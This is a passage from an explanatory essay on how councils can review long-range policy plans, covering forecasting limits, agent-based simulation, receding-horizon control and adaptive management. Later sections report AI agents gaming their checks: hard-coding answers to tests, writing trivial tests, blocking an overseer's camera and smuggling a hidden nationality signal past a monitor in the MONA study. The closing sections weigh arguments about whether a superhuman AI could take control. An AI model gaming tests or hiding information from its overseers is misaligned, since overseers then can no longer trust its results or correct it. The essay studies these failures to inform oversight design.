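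AI benchmarks have a similar problem with relevance. ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and Metaculus has asked bots about podcast rankings. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, calls the relevance of such questions a major issue. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, while the company's clients usually need probabilities for a range of outcomes. A planner's record is therefore most useful to a council when it covers questions like the council's own. For example, accurate forecasts of whether building projects finish on time are little evidence that a planner can forecast commute times.

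### Limits of the world and limits of the forecaster

A forecaster who reliably beats the baseline proves that some skill is possible. A failure to beat it proves much less, because a better method or better data might succeed. Lundberg and colleagues separate these explanations by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

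Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose the grades of children with identical records average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an algorithm predicts 2.8 for all of them. The average squared error is 0.40, of which 0.36 is irreducible error and 0.04 is learning error. Even the best possible prediction, 3.0, would have an error of 0.36.

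The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because this error depends on what the records contain. If one more survey question split the same children into two equal halves averaging 3.3 and 2.7, the irreducible error would fall to 0.27. But a longer survey also makes the learning problem harder. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information had been a yes or no, there would have been far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Adding more children to the data reduces the learning error but leaves the irreducible error unchanged.

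To find the sources of the errors, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. After the last survey, one girl's father died, her mother became depressed and the girl's grades collapsed. A boy at an online school did badly in the one term that counted because he was working in the basement, where he played video games. Neighbours and relatives, whom the survey hadn't covered, helped another girl do better than predicted. The researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

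These stories show how such errors can arise, but not how much of the total error each cause explains. People can nearly always find a reason for a surprising result afterwards, and the interviewers could not check what would have happened if the father had lived.

Salganik and colleagues found that the error in the challenge depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on which technique it used. The 160 teams missed the same children by similar amounts, so a better algorithm probably wouldn't help much. But all the teams had the same records, so the result doesn't rule out better predictions from different records.

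Other signs suggest that forecasters themselves limit accuracy. Someone could correct errors that follow a pattern, such as those of the economists who kept revising their forecasts in the same direction. If averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy, the individuals were making avoidable mistakes given their shared information. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest lead time. The progress of AI systems since 2024 also suggests that they first trailed superforecasters because of limits in the models, since the superforecasters had shown that better forecasts were possible.

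Showing that the world itself limits forecast accuracy is much harder. Meteorologists can run a model of the atmosphere twice from almost identical starting points, but political forecasters have only one history. Tetlock and colleagues note that we can't know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. They suggest testing forecasters on simulated battlefields and financial markets, where researchers can run events many times and measure the true odds. How well the results apply to real events would depend on how closely the simulations resemble them.

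The city council can run a cheaper test on its own plan by asking the planner to forecast past commuting times in other cities, using records from ten cities, then twenty, then forty. If the error stops falling, more records of the same kind won't help much, and the council should test whether a different kind, such as where employers plan to move, would. If the error is still falling at forty, the planner has not reached the limit of what can be predicted from those records.

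## Simulating people's reactions with agent-based models

When no city has tried a plan, there are no records of how people respond to it, but a planner can try it on simulated people in an artificial city. This kind of computer simulation is called an agent-based model. Each agent (a person, household or firm) follows rules for what to do and can affect other agents, and the model adds up the results.

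For the traffic plan, the agents might be 200,000 commuters, each with a home, a workplace and an income. Their environment is the road network, the bus timetable and the parking charges. Every simulated morning, each commuter looks at recent travel times and costs and switches if another choice is clearly better. Commuters interact through queues, because each driver who switches to the bridge slows the others on it.

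The modeller then calibrates the model. Some quantities come straight from data, such as how many people live in each district. Others are unknown, such as how many minutes a commuter must save before switching, and the modeller adjusts these until the simulated traffic matches last year's counts. Because chance affects who tries the bus on which day, the modeller runs the model hundreds of times with different random numbers. Finally, the modeller repeats the runs with the congestion charge added and compares the two sets.

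Total traffic in the model results from the agents' choices rather than from an equation for how traffic responds to the charge, and it may be something that none of the agents wanted. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, illustrate this with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which households of two colours live on a grid. Each household is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, and moves if not. The grid becomes highly segregated, although no household prefers segregation.

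### A riot that depends on one person

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much such a result can depend on a single agent. In its example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

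If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a low enough threshold to follow, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A model that replaced the crowd with 100 copies of its average member would predict no riot in either case, so it would miss both the big riot and the reason it is fragile.

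In general, if r is the share of the crowd now rioting and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

next r = F(r)

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. If their standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just over 12.2, nearly everyone does.

The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and each crowd is a random 100 of its people. Granovetter calculated that 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots, and that another 14% stop at one rioter. Extending his calculation shows that all 100 people riot in only about 3% of crowds, and that the average number of rioters is about 12. Few crowds have close to 12 rioters, so a modeller who reported only the average of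 many runs would describe an unusual outcome.

Real crowds may be less sensitive than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less dependent on the exact mix of thresholds, and so more predictable. In the second crowd, for example, one person joining on impulse would bring in the two people with threshold 2, and then everyone else. A simulation in which agents follow their rules perfectly can therefore exaggerate how fragile a result is.

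### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Most agent-based models of whole economies have aimed only to reproduce general patterns, such as booms and recessions. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tested theirs against later data in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Their model has an agent for each of Austria's 8.9 million people and for each firm, in more than 60 industries. Customers choose firms at random but are more likely to pick large firms or those with low prices. Firms set prices and output using their forecasts of growth and inflation. The researchers took or calculated most of the model's numbers from national accounts, government statistics, census data and counts of the firms in each industry.

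The researchers started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each and averaged the runs. They compared the results with a baseline that forecasts each variable from its own last value, and with a DSGE model, the kind that central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan optimally and understand how the economy works. For forecasts of output from one quarter to three years ahead, the agent-based model's typical error was between 2% smaller and 6% larger than the baseline's. The DSGE model did about as well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

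The model, which simulates millions of people, thus forecast Austria's output about as well as a one-line rule. This is still an achievement for the method, because Poledna and colleagues believe theirs is the first agent-based model to compete with standard ones, and it also forecasts separate industries. But the result gives a reviewer no reason to trust the model's forecast of output over a simpler one.

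When the researchers gave the model the actual later figures for exports, imports and government spending, its forecast error three years ahead fell by more than half. This is partly arithmetic, since all three are components of output. But the result also suggests that a simulation may be more useful for working out what follows from a stated scenario than for predicting which scenario will happen. The researchers used the model this way for Austria's pandemic lockdown and concluded that recovery could take several years, close to what the main Austrian forecasters expected.

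### Financial markets, housing and epidemics

Agent-based models have been more successful at explaining market behaviour. Large price moves tend to come in clusters, and news doesn't account for most of them. Axtell and Farmer cite a study that linked only about a third of the 100 largest daily moves in US shares between 1946 and 1987 to real news. In a simulated stock market from the 1990s, traders learned from experience whether to follow price trends or to judge shares by their dividends. Prices had calm and turbulent periods much like those in real markets, and the turbulence came when more traders followed trends. When the modellers gave every trader a perfect understanding of the dividends, the turbulence disappeared.

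Later models of this kind match the statistics of real price changes, and one fits market volatility substantially better than standard statistical methods. Another was used to compare rules for limiting how much investors may borrow. When borrowing was high, a fixed limit worked better than one that moved with measured risk, like the value-at-risk limits that make banks sell at the same time. A regulator can use this result even if the model can't predict when the next crash will come.

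Axtell and Farmer also count housing markets and the spread of financial crises among the method's main successes. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets to the Austrian model. The method suits epidemics because people differ in whom they meet and how easily they fall ill. Granovetter pointed out that his riot equation also describes how a disease spreads, if a person's threshold is the number of infected people they must meet before catching it.

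### Simulated people built from language models

The agents in these models follow rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2023 researchers have also built agents from language models, which can respond to a policy described in ordinary words. In the best-known test, which began in 2024, 1,052 Americans each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults judge their government's AI strategy, reports that the agents in that test matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

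That figure needs a baseline. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since revised the study and rerun it on a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent that knows only age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
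| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the headline measure, always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. The best-informed agents closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Agents given only demographic facts hardly improved on the baseline, and their answers matched those of an agent told nothing about the person more often than they matched the person's own. A planner who creates "a 45-year-old shopkeeper" from a one-line description will therefore mostly get the answers the model would give for an unspecified person.

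The agents did worse at predicting what people do. In five games played for real money, giving the agents interviews and surveys didn't improve their predictions, and no agent predicted a person's choices better than guessing the average choice would. The agents' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money. In five published experiments, even the best-informed agents typically exaggerated treatment effects almost fivefold. They ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, but with only five experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments.

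The agents' answers also varied too little. Their standard deviation was 87% of the real one for the best-informed agents and 70% for the demographic ones. This could matter a great deal in a model like Granovetter's. If the thresholds in a real crowd have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone riots. A simulation with the same mean but 87% of the standard deviation, or 11.3, ends with about two rioters. So agents can predict each person fairly accurately and still be completely wrong about the crowd. Nobody has measured whether simulated thresholds are compressed as much as survey answers are.

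Simulations are hardest to check for policies that no government has tried, because there is no real outcome to compare with the simulated one. *Conditional Endorsement* lists simulations of a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents, of measures against vaccine hesitancy and of diplomatic positions. Tests such as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which compares agents' views on retirement with those of real participants, measure attitudes, not what people do once a policy changes. The most accurate system in Park and colleagues' study was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, which a planner won't have for a new policy. The researchers also warn that an agent's behaviour may change when its developer updates the model, so a reviewer may be unable to reproduce an earlier simulation.

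### Does simulation answer the Lucas critique?

Lucas objected that statistical models assume people will go on behaving as they did under the old policy. The agents in an agent-based model can respond to the new policy, but they follow rules that the modeller chose, so the accuracy of the model's predictions depends on those rules.

The simulated Austrians, for example, forecast growth and inflation from past values and update their forecasting rule every quarter. If the government announced a new policy, they would learn about it only as it showed up in the data, whereas the people Lucas described might believe the announcement and act on it at once.

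It is often impossible to tell from past data which rule is right. In the earlier example, inflation has stayed around 2% for decades and unemployment is 5%. Suppose the agents in one model expect inflation to equal its past average, while those in another believe whatever target the government announces. Both sets of agents expect 2%, so both models fit the record equally well. If the government then announces 6% inflation and delivers it, unemployment in the first year falls to 3% in the first model and stays at 5% in the second.

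People can fall short of perfect rationality in countless ways, so a modeller with enough freedom can match almost any pattern in the data. Economists call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Poledna and colleagues limited that freedom by taking numbers from official statistics, using one simple forecasting rule for everyone and testing forecasts on later years. These precautions make it harder to fit the past by accident, but they don't show that people would keep the same rule under a very different policy. The economist Steven Durlauf goes further and argues that the method "does not fundamentally affect policy evaluation".

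Evidence from outside the model can help researchers choose between rules. They can observe how people learn in laboratory experiments, or follow individual households through a real policy change. Axtell and Farmer consider models built on such data the most promising kind, but say these models are still at an early stage. Language-model agents can at least take an announcement into account. But agents that pursue money more than people do, and overreact to experimental treatments, may exaggerate how strongly drivers would respond to a charge.

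### Uses for a reviewer

A simulation can reveal reactions that nobody had thought of and show how close a plan is to a point where the outcome changes abruptly. Suppose each shopkeeper in the city centre will leave once a certain share of the other shops have gone, and these thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25%. By Granovetter's calculation, about 6% of the shops leave if the standard deviation is just under 12.2 percentage points, and nearly all leave if it is just over. If a survey of 200 shopkeepers found a standard deviation of 11.5 points, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points either way, so the council couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

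The council can still change the plan to prevent the collapse, without forecasting how many shops will leave. If a rent guarantee raised the average threshold from 25% to 35%, the critical standard deviation would rise from 12.2 to about 19.6, far above the range consistent with the survey. The council should also check how much this result depends on the assumption that thresholds follow a normal distribution.

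To find such points, the reviewer should ask for the full range of results, because an average can hide two very different outcomes. The planner should also run at least two sets of rules that fit the past equally well, and report where their results differ. If the centre empties under both, the council should take the danger seriously, even though the predicted date and numbers are unreliable. If it empties under only one, the council knows which fact about shopkeepers to check before it approves the charge.

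The council can also put real people into the simulation. In participatory modelling, which researchers have used to manage shared natural resources, the people affected replace some of the agents and make their own choices as the simulation runs. A dozen shopkeepers and a bus manager might find ways round the charge that the programmer had not included in the rules. But they would have no money at stake in the simulation, and might behave differently when their own rent depended on their choices.

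## Replanning as results come in

Simulations are most useful before a plan begins. Once it is running, the city itself shows how people respond, and the council can use those results to decide what to do next. Engineers have a systematic method for this, called receding-horizon control or model predictive control, which has been especially successful in industries such as oil refining. The controller repeats four steps:

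1. Measure the current state.
2. Forecast a short way ahead and choose the series of actions with the best forecast result.
3. Carry out only the first action in the series.
4. Measure again and make a new plan.

The forecast always covers the same length of time, so its end moves forward with every step, which gives the method its name. For the congestion charge, the council might measure traffic speeds every quarter, forecast the next two years and work out the best charge for each of the eight quarters. It would then set only the next quarter's charge. Working out the other seven helps the council choose that one sensibly, and it recalculates them three months later.

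### How much frequent replanning helps

Let x be the gap between some quantity and its target. If nobody acts, the gap grows 1.2 times per step, and a random shock of typical size 0.1 adds to it. The controller can add any amount u:

next x = 1.2 · x + u + shock

The gap starts at zero. A controller that has just measured x can choose u = −1.2 · x, which cancels everything except the newest shock. A plan fixed in advance can't respond to shocks that haven't happened yet, and each of them keeps growing. The shocks are independent, so their variances add, and after n steps without a new measurement the typical gap is

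0.1 × √(1 + 1.2² + 1.2⁴ + … + 1.2^(2n−2))

The table gives the typical gap just before the next replanning, or at the end for the fixed plan. The last column shows the result if the planner assumes a growth factor of 1.2 when it is really 1.3.

| Plan | Typical gap | Typical gap if the real growth factor is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for 20 steps | 5.8 | 23 |
| New plan every 5 steps | 0.34 | 0.45 |
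| New plan every step | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Frequent replanning therefore makes up for an inaccurate model as well as bad luck. The rule that held the logistic map near its unstable cycle relied on the same effect.

Delayed measurements remove much of the advantage of replanning. If each reading arrives four steps late, the typical gap is 0.34 even when the controller replans at every step, because its latest reading doesn't reflect the last four shocks.

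### Beyond the end of the forecast

A controller that looks only a short way ahead can make a series of sensible decisions that lead to disaster. Suppose acting is expensive, and the controller looks one step ahead and minimises

(next gap)² + 10 × (action)²

The best choice for a controller that looks one step ahead is u = −0.11 · x, where x is the current gap. This cancels only part of the growth, so the gap grows by 9% at every step. Because the controller applies the same rule each time, the gap grows without limit. If it looks two steps ahead, the gap shrinks by about 2.5% a step, and with three steps it shrinks by 12%. In a complicated system, it is hard to know how far ahead the controller needs to look.

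Engineers can solve this with an end-of-horizon constraint, which requires every plan to finish in a state where the controller can safely keep the system. In the example, the gap must be zero at the end of each plan. Suppose a three-step plan meets this requirement. After its first step, the remaining two actions still bring the gap to zero, and doing nothing then keeps it there. The controller therefore always has an acceptable new plan, whose cost is that of the old plan minus the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan costs no more than this, so the cost falls at every step and the gap can't grow for ever.

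That argument assumes a correct model and no shocks. With shocks, the gap stays near zero but doesn't settle there. In 2000, David Mayne and colleagues surveyed this and related ways of guaranteeing stability.

A city plan needs such a constraint too. If the council judges its planner on two-year forecasts, the planner can improve each forecast by postponing road repairs to the third year. When the plan is revised three months later, the planner can postpone them again to the new third year, which is also outside the forecast. The council can prevent this by requiring every plan to end with roads in at least their present condition and debt below a fixed limit.

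In August 2026, the US government adopted a plan for the Colorado River that proceeds in short steps. The previous century's arrangement was closer to an open-loop plan. A 1922 compact gave each half of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), based on estimated flows from 1906 to 1921. Since 2000, water use has exceeded inflow in most years. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the new framework fixes only outer limits until 2036, such as releases of 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell. The government expects to issue detailed rules within those limits about every two years, and the Interior Department (2026) has issued the first set, for 2027 and 2028. Reviewers of each set should ask how much water the rules require to be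 left in the reservoirs when they expire.

### Policy as an experiment

Receding-horizon control needs a model that is good enough for the next few steps. People who manage forests, fisheries and rivers often don't have one. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management, which treats each policy as an experiment that should improve the model. Holling's book on it came out in 1978 and Walters's in 1986.

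Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, describe adaptive management in six steps. Managers agree on goals with the people affected, list at least two options, and set up models or an experimental design for interpreting the results. They then act, monitor the response and adjust what they do.

Managers often learn most from an action other than the one expected to work best. Suppose one model predicts that raising the congestion charge by £2 will cut traffic by 3%, and another predicts 6%. Monthly traffic typically varies by 4% for other reasons. After twelve months, the average is uncertain by about 1.2 points, which is small enough to tell the models apart fairly reliably. If the council raises the charge by only 50p, the predictions differ by 0.75 points instead of 3, and reaching the same confidence takes 16 years. Small steps, including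 the incremental actions in Drexler's scheme for AI systems, limit the damage from a mistake but can be too small to reveal it.

### The test floods at Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, completed in 1963, traps sand that used to form beaches along the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. People camp on the beaches, and the sand protects archaeological sites. The river below the dam now carries at most a fifth of the sand it once did, and most of that comes from two tributaries.

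The US Geological Survey (USGS) monitors an experiment to rebuild the beaches. According to USGS's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River*, managers wait until the tributaries have left enough sand on the riverbed, then release 31,500 to 45,000 cubic feet of water a second for a few days, compared with a normal 8,000 to 17,000. The flood lifts sand onto the banks. They did this nine times between 1996 and 2023.

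Many beaches grew after the floods and then shrank again. Grams (2019), in *Sandbar deposition caused by high-flow experiments on the Colorado River*, explains that new deposits start eroding as soon as the water falls, and that higher flows and daily flow changes for hydropower speed up the erosion. Three years into a regular programme of floods, USGS reported that frequent enough floods might reverse the decline. The evidence is weak in one respect, because there is only one dam and no second river for comparison, so researchers build several models of the river and see which best explains the changes after each flood.

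Learning what works did not ensure that managers kept doing it. By September 2026 there was enough sand for a flood, but managers had not held one since 2023, according to KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026). Experts told KUNC that one that autumn was highly unlikely. The floods don't change the reservoir's annual release, but they bypass the turbines, which reduces electricity generation. A typical sandbar was smaller than in 2016.

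### Why full adaptive management is rare

Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles in the ecological literature that discussed adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to carry it out, describing 54 projects. Of these projects, 27 gave quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an explicit model. Only four of the 13 clearly show all six steps of adaptive management. One of the four sets rules for hunting waterfowl in the United States, where researchers have compared competing models of the bird populations for decades.

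Part of this rarity may be an illusion. Westgate and colleagues think they probably missed some good projects, particularly those described only in books and technical reports. Another 58 articles described projects that were just being set up, many of them recent. But the obstacles are real:

- Monitoring may have to last for decades, and it can end when funding is cut, policy changes or a key member of staff leaves.
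- Managers and politicians may not want to admit that they don't know which option is best.
- A good experiment may need strongly contrasting treatments, such as unusually heavy logging, which laws or customs can rule out.
- Universities give researchers little reward for the extra work. Articles about adaptive management projects were cited no more often than other articles in the same journals.

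Some agencies adjust their policies whenever something goes wrong and call this adaptive management. Without a model or a comparison, they can't tell whether the adjustment caused any improvement that follows. A reviewer who reads "we will adapt as we learn" in a plan should therefore check whether the plan includes an experiment, a budget for monitoring and alternative policies.

### When feedback fails

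Even well-run feedback can't rescue a plan in four situations:

- The step is irreversible. Measuring traffic after widening a bridge doesn't help the council to narrow it again.
- The effects appear late. The insecticide in the earlier example failed only after its trial had ended.
- Someone can game the measure. If the council pays a bus company for punctuality, the company can cancel late buses. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an AI safety research institute, reports that AI agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves.
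- The harm grows faster than the response. In the flash crash of 2010, no committee could have acted in time, but an automatic pause could.

Several of these problems come down to time. Feedback can prevent an irreversible harm only if

time to detect it + time to respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible

The growing gap shows how to calculate these times. Suppose no single action can exceed 0.5. Once the gap reaches 2.5, it grows by 0.5 per step, as much as the strongest action can remove, and any larger gap is beyond recovery. The plan fixed for 20 steps ends up past this point about two-thirds of the time. If monitoring notices a gap only when it reaches 0.5, the time left is

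ln(2.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln(1.2) ≈ 8.8 steps

Ignoring further shocks, a response that starts eight steps later still works, but one that starts nine steps later fails. Monitoring ten times more sensitive would add about 12.6 steps to the allowable delay, and doubling the strongest permitted action would add about 3.8. The same logarithm appears in the horizon formula, but here the reviewer doesn't have to forecast the gap ten years ahead. The reviewer only needs to know how fast the gap can grow, how small a gap the monitoring can detect and how long a response takes.

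Suppose the city's shops could start an irreversible decline 18 months after the charge begins. The council surveys them every quarter and gets the results two months later, so it may take five months to notice a problem. The committee needs four months to decide, and the law requires three months' notice to suspend the charge. The total is 12 months, which passes the test by six months. With a yearly survey, detection could take 14 months and the total would be 21, so the council would act too late. These figures assume that one survey is enough to show the decline. If the council needs two, the total with quarterly surveys rises to 15 months.

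The test is only as reliable as the estimate of how quickly harm can develop, and it doesn't cover harms that nobody is looking for, such as the unexpected genetic changes in the corn earworm.

People must also be willing to pay for the response. Smallmouth bass, which eat native fish, began spawning in the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam in 2022. In 2024 and 2025 managers released cold water from deep in the reservoir to stop them, apparently with success. The releases cost more than $20 million in replacement electricity, and repeating them in 2026 might have cost up to $40 million, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Feds nix Grand Canyon fish protection flows*. Managers consider recommending a release when the river's average daily temperature stays above 15.5 °C for three days. By August 2026 the temperature had regularly exceeded that for more than a month and was about 20.5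 °C, according to WTOP's *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026). With the reservoir less than a quarter full, government officials put power generation first and decided against a release. They chose to remove the bass and alter their habitat instead.

### Training an AI system on short steps

Gaming is a particular problem for an AI system that learns from the results of its own actions. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study agents that earn a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor in one step and benefit from the missing data in a later one. A person who judged each step separately might see nothing wrong.

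Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the largest

reward now + all expected later rewards

so it learns to prepare strategies that pay off later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

reward now + the overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose usefulness the overseer can recognise. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that works later.

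The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three test environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on the form made its decisions much worse. With MONA, the change had no effect.
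- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

MONA failed when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten text. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. A highly accurate simulator of outcomes could cause the same problem, so the best available forecast is not always the safest source of approval.

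An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect better monitoring to be enough. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

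*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher that has not been peer-reviewed, re-examined the grid game. In the released data, a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases and one trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge actions from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. This is weak evidence that learned oversight is safe, because the agent had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and an agent that mostly fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat.

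MONA therefore still relies on an overseer's foresight, although the overseer judges one step at a time. In the grid game, even quite inaccurate approval could work if the agent planned a few steps ahead for itself, but the cheating returned when the agent planned much further ahead.

### What the reviewer checks

When a plan will change as results come in, the reviewer is approving a procedure and needs to examine it closely. The size of each step matters most. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than any single action that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. The council could limit how much the charge rises each quarter, but it also needs a yearly limit because a series of small increases may change what drivers expect. If these limits make the steps too small to learn from, the council can briefly try a larger change in one district.

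Somebody other than the planner should collect the measurements, and the reviewer should ask how old they will be when the council uses them. Pairing each measure with a second one helps expose gaming or a misleading success. If average speeds in the centre rise because people have stopped going there, a count of visitors will show the drop.

A stopping rule needs a number, a date and a consequence, as in "If more than 12% of shops are empty in any quarterly survey before 2031, the charge is suspended within a month." The council can then set aside money in advance to cover the lost revenue. A promise to "review the charge if trade suffers" has none of the three. The number also has to allow for chance. If the share of empty shops is normally 8%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, this rule would give a false alarm about once in 44 surveys, or 11 years.

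Finally, the reviewer can postpone the irreversible steps. Before widening the bridge in year six, the council could use cones to give the busier direction an extra lane for a few months, and count the cars. It could approve the first five years of the plan now and vote on the widening later, with five years of measurements. For that vote, the council will still need a forecast that holds for as long as the bridge stands, or an argument that the bridge is worth widening under every forecast the evidence allows.

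## Whether shared limits help human reviewers of superhuman planners

The council's checks so far would suit a plan from an ordinary consultant, but a planner may be far more capable than its reviewers. Chaos, reactions and adaptation limit such a planner too. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics, so nothing less intelligent can predict what it cannot. If nobody can foresee the tenth year of the traffic plan, the planner cannot either, so the council may be at less of a disadvantage than the difference in ability suggests.

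### Diminishing returns to skill

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman base an argument about AI risk on this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI systems will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but they doubt that this would let an AI system with long-term goals of its own take control from people.

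Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that by the time an AI system with long-term goals is powerful, people will have very capable short-term AI systems, so the long-term system's advantage over people using those systems may be small.

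Their main reason is that beyond the predictability horizon a simple rule does as well as the best forecaster. Extra skill therefore helps most at middle distances, where simple rules fail but prediction is still possible.

Barak and Edelman compare two companies. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from AI systems, which must explain how each decision would improve something measurable. They might recommend selling a product at a loss, for example, to gain market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every reply. The directors would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to succeed often.

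### Test scores of Swedish chief executives

As evidence that long-range work rewards intelligence less, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
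| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

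The table supports little of this. A long LessWrong reply to the essay pointed out that running a company takes years of experience and many abilities besides the one the test measures, and that companies don't always pick the best person. To see how much the other abilities matter, suppose success depends equally on 12 unrelated traits and someone is in the top 0.1% overall. Their expected score on each trait is 3 ÷ √12, or about 0.87 standard deviations above average, which is almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. But if the same relationship held that far, someone average on the other 11 traits and ten standard deviations above average on the tested one would be just as good overall, and a machine might have such a score even though no human does.

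Scores in the table also rise with company size. Another reader cited a study of the same Swedish records in which chief executives' ability rose steadily with their companies' assets and their pay, although the effect was not very large. Edelman (benedelman on LessWrong) conceded that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty.

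### How much room is left above people

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the group that published Heninger's pinball calculation, argues for a weaker conclusion. It uses "headroom" to mean the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most children learn to force a draw. Chess has a great deal, because computers have beaten the best players since 1997. Pinball has little when the ball bounces many times before returning, because no player can plan that far ahead.

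AI Impacts agrees with Barak and Edelman that chaos lowers the return to extra intelligence, but rejects their claim that long-range work needs less skill, because finding good simple rules and knowing when to apply them can be difficult. Companies may also trade some intelligence for charisma when choosing chief executives, which would also explain the Swedish scores. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts concludes that the difference in skill between people with narrow AI tools and a superintelligence may be smaller than one would expect, but is unlikely to be close to zero.

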